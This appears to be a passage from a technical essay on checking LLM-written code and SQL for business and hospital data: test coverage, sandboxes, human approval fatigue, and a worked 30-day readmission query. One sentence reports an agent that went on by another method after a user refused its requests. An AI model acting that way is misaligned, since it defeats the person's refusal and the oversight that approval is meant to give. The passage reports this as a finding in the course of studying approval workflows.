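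The accuracy stage can therefore catch code that runs and returns a wrong answer, but only on cases that someone included. If every policy in the insurer's test data has one claim, the faulty join gives the right total and passes. None of the 400 tasks tested database joins, so the 96% pass rate does not show how often a model would write them correctly. The security scanners missed 5 of 20 vulnerable programs, which is a reason to keep a restricted database account in addition to the scanners.

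Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while having a model handle each transaction took 552 tokens per transaction, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 runs. A monthly report would take almost a year and a half to reach that point, but a company that produces one would care more about having the calculation done the same way every month.

Fixed code works less well on untidy text. On scanned invoices, code without a model got 20.3% of the key fields right, while code that called a model to read each field got 80.0%. *Compiled AI* therefore recommends fixed code for well-structured work, fixed code with narrow model calls when some steps involve reading text, and a free-running agent only when nobody can specify the steps in advance.

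The four stages are automatic, but the code is short enough for a person to review as well. The reviewed code is much like one of Bray and colleagues' approved programs, except that a model wrote the first draft. It shares their drawback that a user with a new question has to wait for a new program.

### Sandboxes and human approval

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, but it doesn't stop the program from calculating a sum incorrectly or printing patient records for a model outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

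A person who approves each run could in principle catch any error, but people tire of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

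Frequent approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. Refusing requests doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several, and the agent carried on by another method.

Wu and colleagues tie each approval to one exact query. Software calculates a fingerprint from the query and its settings, so even a new date range needs new approval. Each approval works only once. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one query and running another, but it doesn't help the person approving the query understand the SQL.

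Asking users to approve generated SQL has a serious limit, because they struggle to find and repair errors in it. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reviews earlier studies of this problem, including one in which people with special repair tools were no faster or more accurate than people who edited the SQL by hand. A manager who can't read a join will probably approve a query that wrongly doubles a premium. Approval is more useful for rare, consequential actions, such as changes to live records, than for routine queries that a user must approve dozens of times a day.

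### One question, two routes

An organisation can use both methods, with plans for figures that recur and that someone may have to defend, and model-written code for exploration on de-identified or synthetic data. M3 similarly combines ready-made tools for common clinical requests with free-form SQL. The following route combines parts that researchers have built separately, though none of these studies tested the whole route.

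Suppose a hospital manager asks what share of discharges last quarter led to a readmission within 30 days. The plan system has no such measure. It refuses, records the missing definition, and offers to explore the question on a de-identified copy of the records. There the model writes its own SQL, using a read-only account with a time limit. Its first attempt at counting the readmissions is:

```
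SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM admissions a
JOIN admissions b
  ON b.patient_id = a.patient_id
 AND b.admitted_on > a.discharged_on
 AND b.admitted_on <= a.discharged_on + 30;
```

Consider a patient who stayed in hospital on 1–2 March, 10–12 March and 20–21 March. The query returns 3, because it pairs the first stay with both later ones and the second stay with the third. But only two discharges led to a readmission. An analyst notices this and has the query count each discharge once:

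```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM admissions a
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM admissions b
  WHERE b.patient_id = a.patient_id
    AND b.admitted_on > a.discharged_on
    AND b.admitted_on <= a.discharged_on + 30
);
```

This returns 2, but the manager still shouldn't put the exploratory result in a report. De-identification often shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, which preserves the gap between two stays but makes "last quarter" meaningless. (In M3's tests, the current date was 31 December 2100.) Synthetic records are even more limited, since they can show that a query works but not the hospital's real rate.

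If the hospital wants the figure regularly, the analyst turns the query into a proposed definition. This means settling questions that the SQL left open, such as whether a planned return for chemotherapy counts as a readmission:

```
measure:     readmission_rate_30d
formula:     discharges followed by an unplanned readmission
             within 30 days / all discharges of living patients
one_row_is:  a discharge
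period:      date of discharge
available:   30 days after the period ends
owner:       head of quality
version:     1.0
```

The 30-day wait is necessary because a patient discharged on the last day of the quarter could return at any time in the following month.

The analyst then tests the query on invented patients with known answers, including the patient with three stays, one with a planned return, one who died in hospital, one who came back on day 30, and one who came back on day 31. Next, the hospital runs the query on the real records inside its own systems, and a clinician compares a sample of the results with the patients' notes. Once the head of quality approves the definition, a programmer makes the query available to the compiler. Wu and colleagues' dashboards go through similar stages: planned, drafted, built, verified and published.

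From then on, the model only has to fill in a plan:

```
{ "measure": "readmission_rate_30d",
  "period": { "from": "2026-07-01", "to": "2026-09-30" },
  "group_by": "ward" }
```

The executor runs version 1.0 with the user's own permissions, and a data-flow rule removes any ward with too few patients.

If the manager next wonders whether patients without a follow-up appointment return more often, the question goes back to the de-identified copy. The weak point of this arrangement is the time people need to review new definitions. If approval takes three months, some managers will put exploratory figures in their reports, however clearly the system labels them.
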